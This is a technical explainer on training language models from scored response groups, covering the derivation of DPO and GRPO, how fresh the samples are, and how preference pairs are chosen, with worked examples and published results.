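# Offline preference pairs and on-policy training from scored response groups

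## Scored response groups, preference pairs and on-policy training

After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further to make its answers more helpful or more often correct. Much of this later work, called post-training, compares answers to the same question. The model answers a question several times, a scorer gives each answer a number, and a training step makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. Developers commonly use the scores in one of two ways. They can take one good and one bad answer from each group, store them as a pair, and train on the stored pairs later, usually with a loss called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Or they can use all the scores right after sampling, in an update such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then discard the answers and sample new ones.

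*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning that developers were then using to fit models to human preferences. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced GRPO. Both methods start from the same objective, so their differences can be stated fairly exactly.

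### The shared objective

Reinforcement learning papers call the language model a policy and write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model generates a response by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time at random from a probability distribution, so repeated runs on one prompt can give different responses. A response group is a set of $G$ responses to one prompt, each with a score $r$. The score may come from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to output a single number; a judge model, a language model instructed to grade responses; or a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with a known one and returns only right or wrong.

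Raising the score without any restraint is risky. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy that moves far enough leaves that region. The policy can also collapse onto a single high-scoring response and lose its variety. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

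$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, define it as an average over responses drawn from the first distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

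The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when the two models agree. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. At 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is about 0.64. The training objective multiplies the divergence by a constant $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the average reward. With $\beta=1$, the move to 0.9 improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.37.

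A developer cannot differentiate this objective directly because it is an average over discrete text generated by the policy being trained. DPO uses algebra to avoid this problem, while GRPO estimates the gradient from samples.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

The derivation begins by asking which policy would be best if the reward were known. Multiplying the objective by $-1/\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$. Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model:

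$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$ for each prompt. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. If one response scores two points above another and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by $e^2$, about 7.4. With $\beta=2$, the factor is about 2.7.

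This formula is of little direct use, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward that a given optimal policy implies:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last ingredient is a model of how preferences arise from rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ at

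$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so when the implied reward goes into this formula the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two language models. Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and choose the weights that make the recorded preferences most likely. Write $h_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the log-ratio of a response, which is positive when the policy gives that response more probability than the reference model does. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$,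 the DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every pair. With $\beta=0.1$, raising the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowering that of the rejected one by 5 reduces the loss to about 0.31. The loss has no separate KL term, and the KL penalty enters only through the reference model in the denominator of each log-ratio.

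Other methods apply different loss functions to the same log-ratio difference. Tang and colleagues show that DPO uses the logistic loss from binary classification, Identity Policy Optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, and SLiC uses a hinge loss. They also qualify the derivation above. The global minimiser of such a loss matches the optimal policy for the corresponding reward, but during training the loss restrains the policy only through the responses in the dataset. This restraint generally differs from the KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses.

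In the original DPO recipe, people compare two responses and no reward model is needed. With scored groups, a scorer labels the preferences by ranking the responses. Needing a scorer removes some of the simplicity DPO gains by not using a reward model.

### From the objective to the GRPO update

GRPO belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods. These sample responses, work out for each one an advantage (how much better it did than expected), and shift the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Its direct ancestor is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed at OpenAI and tried on simulated robots and Atari games. For language models PPO normally needs a second network, the value function, to predict the expected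 score, and this network is usually about as large as the policy itself. In *DeepSeekMath* Shao and colleagues dropped it and took the average score of the group as the expectation. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

When the scorer gives one score per response, every token in that response receives the same advantage. Token $t$ of response $i$ then contributes the term

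$$J_{i,t}=\min\!\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}$$

The update maximises the average of these terms, taken first over the tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses in the group. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it, which the papers call the old policy. $\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}$ estimates the divergence from the reference model at each token as $u-\log u-1$, with $u$ the token's reference probability divided by its current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

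Developers use clipping because sampling takes a lot of compute and they want to make several weight updates from each batch. At the first update, the current and old policies are the same, so every ratio is one. After that they diverge, and Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on one batch without a safeguard often lead to destructively large changes. With clipping at $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its value at sampling no longer increases the objective. With a negative advantage, the same is true of lowering the probability below 0.8 times that value. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula keeps the unclipped term, so the update still corrects it. Across seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues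 measured an average score of 0.82 with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The networks were small, so the size of the effect may be different for language models.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping limits the incentive to change the policy but does not bound the ratio or the KL divergence, so the name "trust region" can overstate what clipping does. *DeepSeekMath* reports that the original GRPO run used 64 responses per question, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a single weight update after each round of sampling. If this means one gradient step per round, as it seems to, every ratio was one and clipping had no effect.

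Published versions of GRPO differ in several details, so a result reported for "GRPO" is for a specific version. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator of the advantage to prevent division by zero when all scores in a group are equal. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) both omit the KL penalty to encourage the policy to explore. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and it omits the division by response length because that can bias training.

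DPO and GRPO both use scores only to compare responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to every score on a prompt therefore changes neither the ranking that produces DPO's pairs nor any response's distance from the mean, which GRPO uses.

### The choice of loss and the age of the samples

Developers can choose how scores enter the loss, as pairs or as advantages, separately from how old the responses are when training uses them. People often combine these choices by calling DPO the offline method and GRPO the online one. *DeepSeekMath* separates them in its general formula for the gradient of a training method, which has a data source that determines where the responses come from and a gradient coefficient that determines how strongly each response affects the weights. Ordinary DPO and ordinary GRPO differ in both choices, so comparing them cannot show which choice caused a difference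 in results.

Lanchantin and colleagues describe the age of responses with $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the sampling model. In offline training $s$ is infinite because the starting model (or some other source) generates every response before training begins. In on-policy training $s=1$, so each update uses responses from the current weights. Everything between is semi-online. At $s=100$, for example, a response may be up to 99 updates old when it enters the loss. Papers use "online" to mean much the same thing as on-policy, although strictly it can also refer to feedback that arrives during training, whatever the source of the responses.

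DPO exists at every one of these ages.

- Offline is the original recipe. Rafailov and colleagues sample two responses per prompt from the reference model, collect labels, and then train on the fixed set. They also allow for public datasets whose responses came from some other model. In that case they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, to narrow the mismatch.

- Semi-online DPO appears most often as iterative DPO. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it as a hybrid: the current model generates a new preference dataset for each round, and within the round training proceeds as it would offline. The reference model may stay fixed or move up to the previous round's policy.

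- On-policy DPO is the method of Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each step they draw two responses from the current policy, ask a larger language model which is better, and apply the DPO loss at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for larger groups, which scores $K$ fresh responses and pairs the highest with the lowest.

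Two studies kept the loss fixed and varied only the age of the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues trained with the DPO loss offline, at $s=1$, and at intermediate values of $s$ (10 and 100 for mathematics, 5 and 10 for general instructions). Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, did much the same with IPO, keeping the loss and the set of hyperparameters fixed and changing only where the responses came from. In both studies, fresher samples gave better results than a fixed dataset.

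The grid has fewer GRPO settings. Lanchantin and colleagues kept GRPO at $s=1$, reasoning that PPO's proof for slightly old samples relies on step-by-step advantages, which GRPO does not have. DPO has no comparable restriction because its formula contains no term for the model that sampled the responses. A developer can therefore compute the loss on responses from any source, but the loss does not show when those responses have stopped resembling what the policy now produces.

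Training involves three roles, which are the policy being trained, the model that sampled the responses, and the reference model that anchors the penalty. In offline DPO on self-generated pairs, which are sampled from the starting model, that model fills all three roles at the first update. From the second update on, the policy differs from the sampling model and the reference model.

Self-generated pairs are therefore on-policy only at the start of training. Guo and colleagues divide the mismatch into an initial shift, between the model that wrote the dataset and the model at the start of training, and a gradual shift, between the starting model and the model as training changes it. Sampling from the starting model removes only the initial shift. The gradual shift can be quick because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training raises the probability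 of each token in a 500-token response by one per cent, the response becomes about 145 times more probable. *DeepSeekMath* describes the same pattern, with samples from the current policy and the starting model differing little early in training and more later.

Loose use of the term "on-policy" hides how old a dataset is. *InCo-DPO* (2025), for example, divides preference data into on-policy data, which the current policy model generates, and off-policy data, which comes from other models or human annotators. A dataset sampled once from the starting model is on-policy by this definition when it is sampled, but people may still call it on-policy thousands of updates later, when it is offline data. For any such dataset, it is useful to ask how many updates ago the model sampled it.

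### One group of eight

Suppose a model answers a prompt eight times and a reward model scores the responses 9, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.29. The simplest preference pair is best-versus-worst, with the response scored 9 as chosen and the response scored 1 as rejected. GRPO uses each score's deviation from the mean, either as is or divided by the standard deviation.

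| Score | Role in the best-versus-worst pair | Deviation from the mean | Deviation divided by 2.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | chosen | +4 | +1.75 |
| 7 | unused | +2 | +0.87 |
| 6 | unused | +1 | +0.44 |
| 5 | unused | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | unused | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | unused | −1 | −0.44 |
| 3 | unused | −2 | −0.87 |
| 1 | rejected | −4 | −1.75 |

The preference loss uses only the two responses in the pair and which one ranked higher. It doesn't use their scores, 9 and 1, or the six responses that scored between them. GRPO gives six responses a non-zero weight, and the two that scored exactly the mean contribute only to the KL penalty, if the recipe has one. The responses in either column could be minutes old or thousands of updates old.

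A verifier would score the same group more coarsely, giving each right response 1 and each wrong one 0. If three of the eight were right, the mean would be 0.375, and each right response would deviate from it by +0.625 and each wrong one by −0.375. There would then be no single best or worst response to pick. Lanchantin and colleagues draw one right response and one wrong response at random.

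## Rules for choosing the pair from a scored group

A group of eight responses contains 28 possible pairs, and in the usual DPO recipe a developer keeps one per prompt. The DPO loss does not use the scores, so they affect training only through the choice of pair.

### Selection procedures

The most common rule pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, usually from a group of $n=5$. This rule works best with scores that can take many values, because right-or-wrong scores leave several responses tied at each end. Lanchantin and colleagues instead pick one right and one wrong response at random, so a group with three right responses out of eight has 15 equally likely pairs.

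Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tried choosing pairs at set points of the score distribution. For each prompt, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's scores, then took the responses closest to points such as $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$. In a small group, these are often the best and worst responses. For the earlier group of eight (scored 9, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1), the two points are 9.58 and 0.42, so the rule picks the 9 and the 1. In a group of 200 with normally distributed scores, the best and worst responses lie on average about 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, so this rule usually picks different responses from the best-versus-worst rule.

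Other procedures involve chance. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, introduced a method called RSO. They argued that the best data for estimating the optimal policy $\pi^*$ are pairs sampled from $\pi^*$ itself. Nobody can sample from it directly, but it is a reweighted version of the reference model, so a developer can filter the reference model's samples until they roughly follow it. Liu and colleagues sample 64 responses from the starting model and accept each one with probability

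$$p=\exp\left(\frac{r-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the responses not yet accepted. They go through the remaining responses again until they have accepted eight. In the group scored 9 to 1, with $\beta=2$, the first pass accepts the 9 for certain, the 7 with probability 0.37, each 5 with probability 0.14 and the 1 with probability 0.02. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the top scorers survive, which Liu and colleagues think puts too much trust in the reward model. A very large $\beta$ lets nearly everything through. Of the four values they tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 worked best.

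Liu and colleagues compared two ways of pairing the eight accepted responses. First-round ranking splits them into four pairs, and a reward model picks the winner of each. Tournament ranking then pairs the winners with each other, which gives seven pairs in total and uses the strong responses several times. The test used summaries of Reddit posts and a policy of 770 million parameters. Judged by the reward model that had labelled the pairs, the tournament raised the win rate from 92.4 to 93.4 per cent. Judged by PaLM 2-L, a separate language model, the win rate was 71.9 per cent with first-round ranking and 71.7 with the tournament. Eight unfiltered samples with first-round ranking reached 68.5 per cent on the same judge, so in this test the filter helped but the tournament didn't. At 11 billion parameters the filter's advantage was less consistent, at 0.35 points on summaries and 3.5 on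 dialogue.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, apply a similar formula to pairs. They sample six responses, which makes 15 pairs, and accept each pair with probability

$$p_{ij}=\exp\left(\frac{\Delta_{ij}-\Delta_{\max}}{\beta_{\text{rs}}}\right)$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the gap between the two scores and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the widest gap in the group. The higher-scoring response becomes the chosen one. (The published pseudocode subtracts scores in list order, so some wide gaps would come out negative. Presumably the gap should be positive.) For the eight scores above and $\beta_{\text{rs}}=2$, the rule accepts the 9 and the 1 for certain and the 9 and the 3 with probability 0.37. One prompt can contribute several pairs or just one. Ge and colleagues also have a version for advantage-based training, which accepts every response above the group mean and a falling share of those below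 it.

### Filters for ties, small gaps and length

Two responses with equal scores give no preference to learn, so developers normally drop such pairs. Random acceptance alone doesn't always drop them. With $\beta_{\text{rs}}=2$, the Ada-RS formula accepts the pair of responses that both scored 5 with probability 0.02, and the order of the list would decide which one training favours. Developers can instead break ties with a second criterion. The plain DPO baseline in *Ada-RS* prefers right responses to wrong ones and, among right responses, shorter ones to longer ones.

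Requiring a minimum gap between the two responses' scores also removes near-ties. The right threshold depends on the scorer, because one reward model may spread its scores over a range of 1 and another over a range of 40. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes it easier to reuse a threshold with a different scorer.

Length needs attention because a scorer that favours long answers will produce chosen responses that are longer than the rejected ones, and the model may learn to write more. A developer can discard pairs whose lengths differ too much, or subtract a length penalty before selecting the pair. Ge and colleagues subtract a penalty. They train a model that calls shopping tools, and they want it to skip its written reasoning when a request is easy. Their score is

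$$r=c-\alpha\,s\,\ell$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct tool call and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the number of sentences of reasoning, and $s$ is the share of the group that is correct. The penalty is therefore heavier on prompts that the model usually gets right.

With $\alpha=0.01$ and all six responses correct, a response with 20 sentences of reasoning scores 0.8 and one with none scores 1. If these are the lowest and highest scores in the group, the rule accepts the two responses as a pair, and the model learns to be brief. If only three of the six are correct, the same two responses score 0.9 and 1, while a wrong response with 20 sentences scores −0.1. The widest gap is then 1.1, and at $\beta_{\text{rs}}=0.1$ the chance of accepting the two correct responses as a pair falls to about 1 in 20,000. Almost every accepted pair therefore contains one correct and one wrong response. Together, the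 scoring and the acceptance rule make the model learn correctness first, and brevity only on prompts it already answers correctly and reliably.

### Best versus worst in larger groups

Xiao and colleagues tested whether larger groups, which should contain a better best response, also lead to better training. They used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, as well as the instruction-tuned releases Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For each prompt, they sampled between 5 and 200 responses, scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst for DPO training. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. The figures below are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

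Larger groups did not reliably raise the win rate. The fine-tuned Llama model's win rate fluctuated, and the fine-tuned Mistral model's did not improve either. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rose slightly, then fell. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's was 23.75 per cent before training, and after training it was 45.23 per cent with 5 samples, 46.88 with 20, 42.98 with 60 and 43.11 with 200.

They then took 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 runs in all. The best results generally came from a chosen response at the maximum or at $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the pair at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$ reached 48.18 per cent, about 3 points above pairing the best and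 worst of the usual 5 samples and about 5 points above pairing the best and worst of the same 200. A narrow pair, chosen at $\mu+2\sigma$ and rejected at $\mu+\sigma$, reached 34.63 per cent. No pairing left a model worse than it was before training.

A smaller set of runs with 400 responses per prompt, again on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, shows the pattern more clearly.

| Rejected response | Win rate, chosen at the maximum | Win rate, chosen at $\mu+2\sigma$ |
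|---|---|---|
| minimum | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| $\mu$ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42 | – |

When the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, moving the rejected response anywhere between $\mu-2\sigma$ and the mean changes the win rate by less than a point. Moving it from $\mu-2\sigma$ to the minimum lowers the win rate by 7 points. The exact choice within that range therefore matters less than avoiding the lowest-scoring response and those that score nearly as high as the chosen one.

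The size of the gain is uncertain. With 805 questions, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points from the choice of questions alone, so differences of a point or two between single runs mean little. The gain also depends on the baseline. Xiao and colleagues quote an earlier DPO run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by Meng and colleagues, that reached 48.2 per cent with ordinary best-versus-worst pairs from five samples. The 48.18 is no improvement on that run, and the 400-sample result of 49.09 is less than a point better. Stronger evidence comes from the comparison within Xiao and colleagues' own set-up, where best-versus-worst pairs fell behind as the groups grew.

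Their practical recipe avoids estimating the distribution. A developer draws five responses and takes the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then draws more and takes the highest-scoring of all $n$ as chosen. Xiao and colleagues describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but for normally distributed scores it averages $\mu-1.16\sigma$. Judging by the table, the difference hardly matters. All four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. When Skywork was used as the reward model instead, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved and then levelled off.

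Xiao and colleagues interpret the training loss as a sign of overfitting. Among six datasets with the same chosen responses, the best-versus-worst pairs reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best model. The loss barely fell on the narrowest pairs, the maximum against $\mu+2\sigma$. As $n$ grew from 5 to 400, the loss on best-versus-worst pairs also reached a lower level, while the win rate declined. These curves show that the model separates the extreme pairs easily, but they don't establish overfitting without the loss on unseen pairs of the same kind. Easy pairs would produce a low training loss even if the model had learned something general but useless, such as how to recognise broken text.

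They also argue on theoretical grounds that a wide score gap saturates the loss and leaves little gradient. But the argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss where the log-ratios belong. The log-ratios start at zero for every pair, whatever the score gap, so the loss can saturate only later, if training separates the extreme pairs faster than the others.

### Scorer error and the worst response

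Scoring errors in large groups are not enough to explain the decline. Among 200 responses, the one with the highest score sometimes ranks first only because the scorer overrated it.

Suppose each score is the sum of a true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, error then accounts for half of a score's distance from the mean, whatever the group size. In a group of 5, the top score averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, of which 0.58 is quality and 0.58 is error. In a group of 200, it averages 2.75, with about 1.37 from each. As the group grows from 5 to 200, the bottom response gets worse as fast as the top one gets better, and the share of pairs in which the rejected response is truly better falls from about 8 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Under these assumptions, larger groups give better chosen responses and more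 reliable labels. A different ratio of error variance to quality variance would change error's share of the distance, but that share would still not depend on group size.

When scoring errors have heavier tails, sampling more responses can make the data worse. For example, if a scorer gives one response in a hundred an extremely high score regardless of its quality, a group of 5 has a 5 per cent chance of containing such a response, which then becomes the chosen one. In a group of 200, the chance is 87 per cent. If quality and ordinary errors follow the same distributions as before, the average quality of the chosen response falls from about 0.78 standard deviations above the mean in the group of 5 to about 0.26 in the group of 200.

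The decline in the 400-sample results seems to come from the choice of rejected response. With the highest-scoring responses as chosen in both runs, rejecting the minimum gave 42.01 per cent, while rejecting the response near $\mu-2\sigma$ gave 49.09. Moving the chosen response inwards to $\mu+2\sigma$ while still rejecting the minimum made the result slightly worse. These results make reward-model errors at the top an unlikely cause of the decline, although large errors do occur. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025), Huang, Wu and colleagues give an example from a public preference dataset in which the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, but one example doesn't show how common such errors are.

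This could happen in at least two ways. The lowest-scoring response may be a good one that the scorer misjudged, in which case DPO trains the model against it. Or it may be so poor that the model learns nothing useful from rejecting it. A response that breaks off or repeats itself is easy to tell from a good answer, and once the model has learned the difference, the gradient from the pair shrinks. The model then gets little practice at preferring a good answer over an ordinary one.

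The second explanation fits the low training loss better, though not decisively. In the table, moving from $\mu-2\sigma$ to the lowest score loses 7 points, while moving from $\mu-2\sigma$ to the mean loses less than one. If scores were normal, the lowest of 400 would be about 3 standard deviations below the mean, only one further than $\mu-2\sigma$. The worst responses may therefore be different in kind, or the distribution may have a long lower tail. Asking people or a second reward model to rescore the bottom responses would help separate misjudged answers from bad ones.

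### Wide and narrow margins

Studies of which pairs to keep appear to disagree about whether a large or small margin is better. Much of the disagreement comes from two different quantities with similar names. The explicit margin is the gap between the scorer's two scores. The implicit margin is the gap that a language model's own probabilities imply, for DPO usually

$$\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]$$

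with $h_\theta$ the log-ratio to the reference model. A pair can have a large explicit margin and a small implicit one, which means that the scorer sees a clear difference that the model has yet to learn.

One reason to require a large explicit margin is that it makes the preference labels more reliable. In the normal model with equal variances, two responses at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu+\sigma$ are in the wrong order about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for responses at $\mu+2\sigma$ and $\mu-2\sigma$. Ge and colleagues found that stricter selection helped. With $\beta_{\text{rs}}=1$, they kept about 96,000 pairs and their model called tools correctly 84.1 per cent of the time. With $\beta_{\text{rs}}$ close to zero, which keeps only the pairs with the widest gap in each group, they kept about 12,000 pairs and reached 90.0 per cent, the highest accuracy of their DPO runs.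 All these runs included an NLL term, an extra loss that raises the likelihood of the chosen responses. Removing it at $\beta_{\text{rs}}=0.1$ lowered accuracy from 89.2 to 63.8 per cent.

This does not contradict Xiao and colleagues, because the widest pair among six responses is far less extreme than the widest among 200. In a tool-calling task, the widest pair among six usually consists of a correct response and an incorrect one. The runs also differed in the number of pairs, so the amount of training could explain some of the effect.

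Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for choosing pairs with small implicit margins. The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin and $\sigma$ here is the logistic function. The weight is 0.5 at $m=0$ and 0.12 at $m=2$, so a pair the model already separates contributes little. Qi and colleagues rank the pairs in a dataset by this margin and keep the lowest 10 per cent. Across four datasets, their method beat five other selection methods, and it beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5 per cent of cases.

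The argument has two weaknesses. Qi and colleagues usually measure the margin with a different, already trained model, so a pair that is hard for that model may not be hard for the one they train. They also rank by the signed margin, which puts pairs with negative values first. At $m=-2$ the gradient weight is 0.88, higher than at zero. The model may be ranking such a pair wrongly and need correction, or the pair may be mislabeled, in which case training gives the error extra weight.

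Huang and colleagues combine the two margins. They note that at the optimum of the shared objective the implicit margin equals the explicit one, so the difference between them measures how much a pair has left to teach:

$$M_{\text{AP}}=|\Delta r|-|m|$$

where $\Delta r$ is the explicit margin and $m$ is again the implicit one. Before training, the DPO log-ratios are all zero, so in practice they use the average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. The absolute values are there to handle disagreement. In the example of the wrong answer, the model's own margin was −5.5 against the reward model's 6.2. A signed difference would be 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would mark the pair as very valuable. With absolute values it is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, and the pair drops down the ranking. This protects against scorer errors, at the price of also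 passing over pairs on which the model is confidently wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested the measure by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on only the top 40 per cent of existing pairs, about 24,000. They mainly used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Selecting pairs by large explicit margin alone or by small implicit margin alone worked better than choosing a random 40 per cent. The combined measure did best, beating random selection on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other.

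These selection studies mostly cover which prompts' pairs to keep, while Xiao and colleagues cover which pair to form from a group. A developer could combine the two by avoiding the lowest-scoring response in each group, then favoring prompts where the scorer clearly separates the paired responses and the model does not.

### Chosen quality and rejected quality

A wide margin can come from a better chosen response or a worse rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), Pan, Cai and colleagues vary the two separately. They start with theory. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses for a prompt. If a dataset draws the two independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

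$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. Pan and colleagues argue that two rejected distributions can differ greatly where chosen responses are rare and still lead to similar policies. The formula gives the chosen and rejected distributions the same exponent, so it doesn't show that chosen quality must matter more. The independence assumption also doesn't hold for best-versus-worst pairs, where the chosen response always has the higher score. With such labels, the loss can keep falling as the log-ratio gap widens, and the scores set no finite target for that gap.

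The experiments are more persuasive. Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each prompt, mainly from existing datasets and other models, and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and averaged the results of three runs. These are the AlpacaEval 2 results for training on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset:

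- With the worst response as rejected, raising the chosen response from low to best lifted the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5 per cent.

- With the best response as chosen, changing the rejected one from high to worst moved it only from 33.6 to 36.5.

The pattern was similar on a smaller dataset, where scores varied by 5.7 points when the chosen response changed and by 1.7 when the rejected response changed. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, moved by less than 2 points in either case, so the finding applies mainly to open-ended conversation.

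Another comparison kept the chosen responses identical and changed only the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses. Widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 in a different dataset raised the win rate by 0.8 points. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 points. A large gap seems to help mostly because pairs with large gaps tend to have good chosen responses.

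This is compatible with the 7 points that Xiao and colleagues gained by changing only the rejected response, because the two studies cover different ranges. The worst of five responses is usually not very extreme, and Xiao and colleagues saw little difference between $\mu-2\sigma$ and the mean. Both sets of results fit the view that the rejected response can vary widely without much effect, unless it comes from the far bottom of a large group or is too close to the chosen one.

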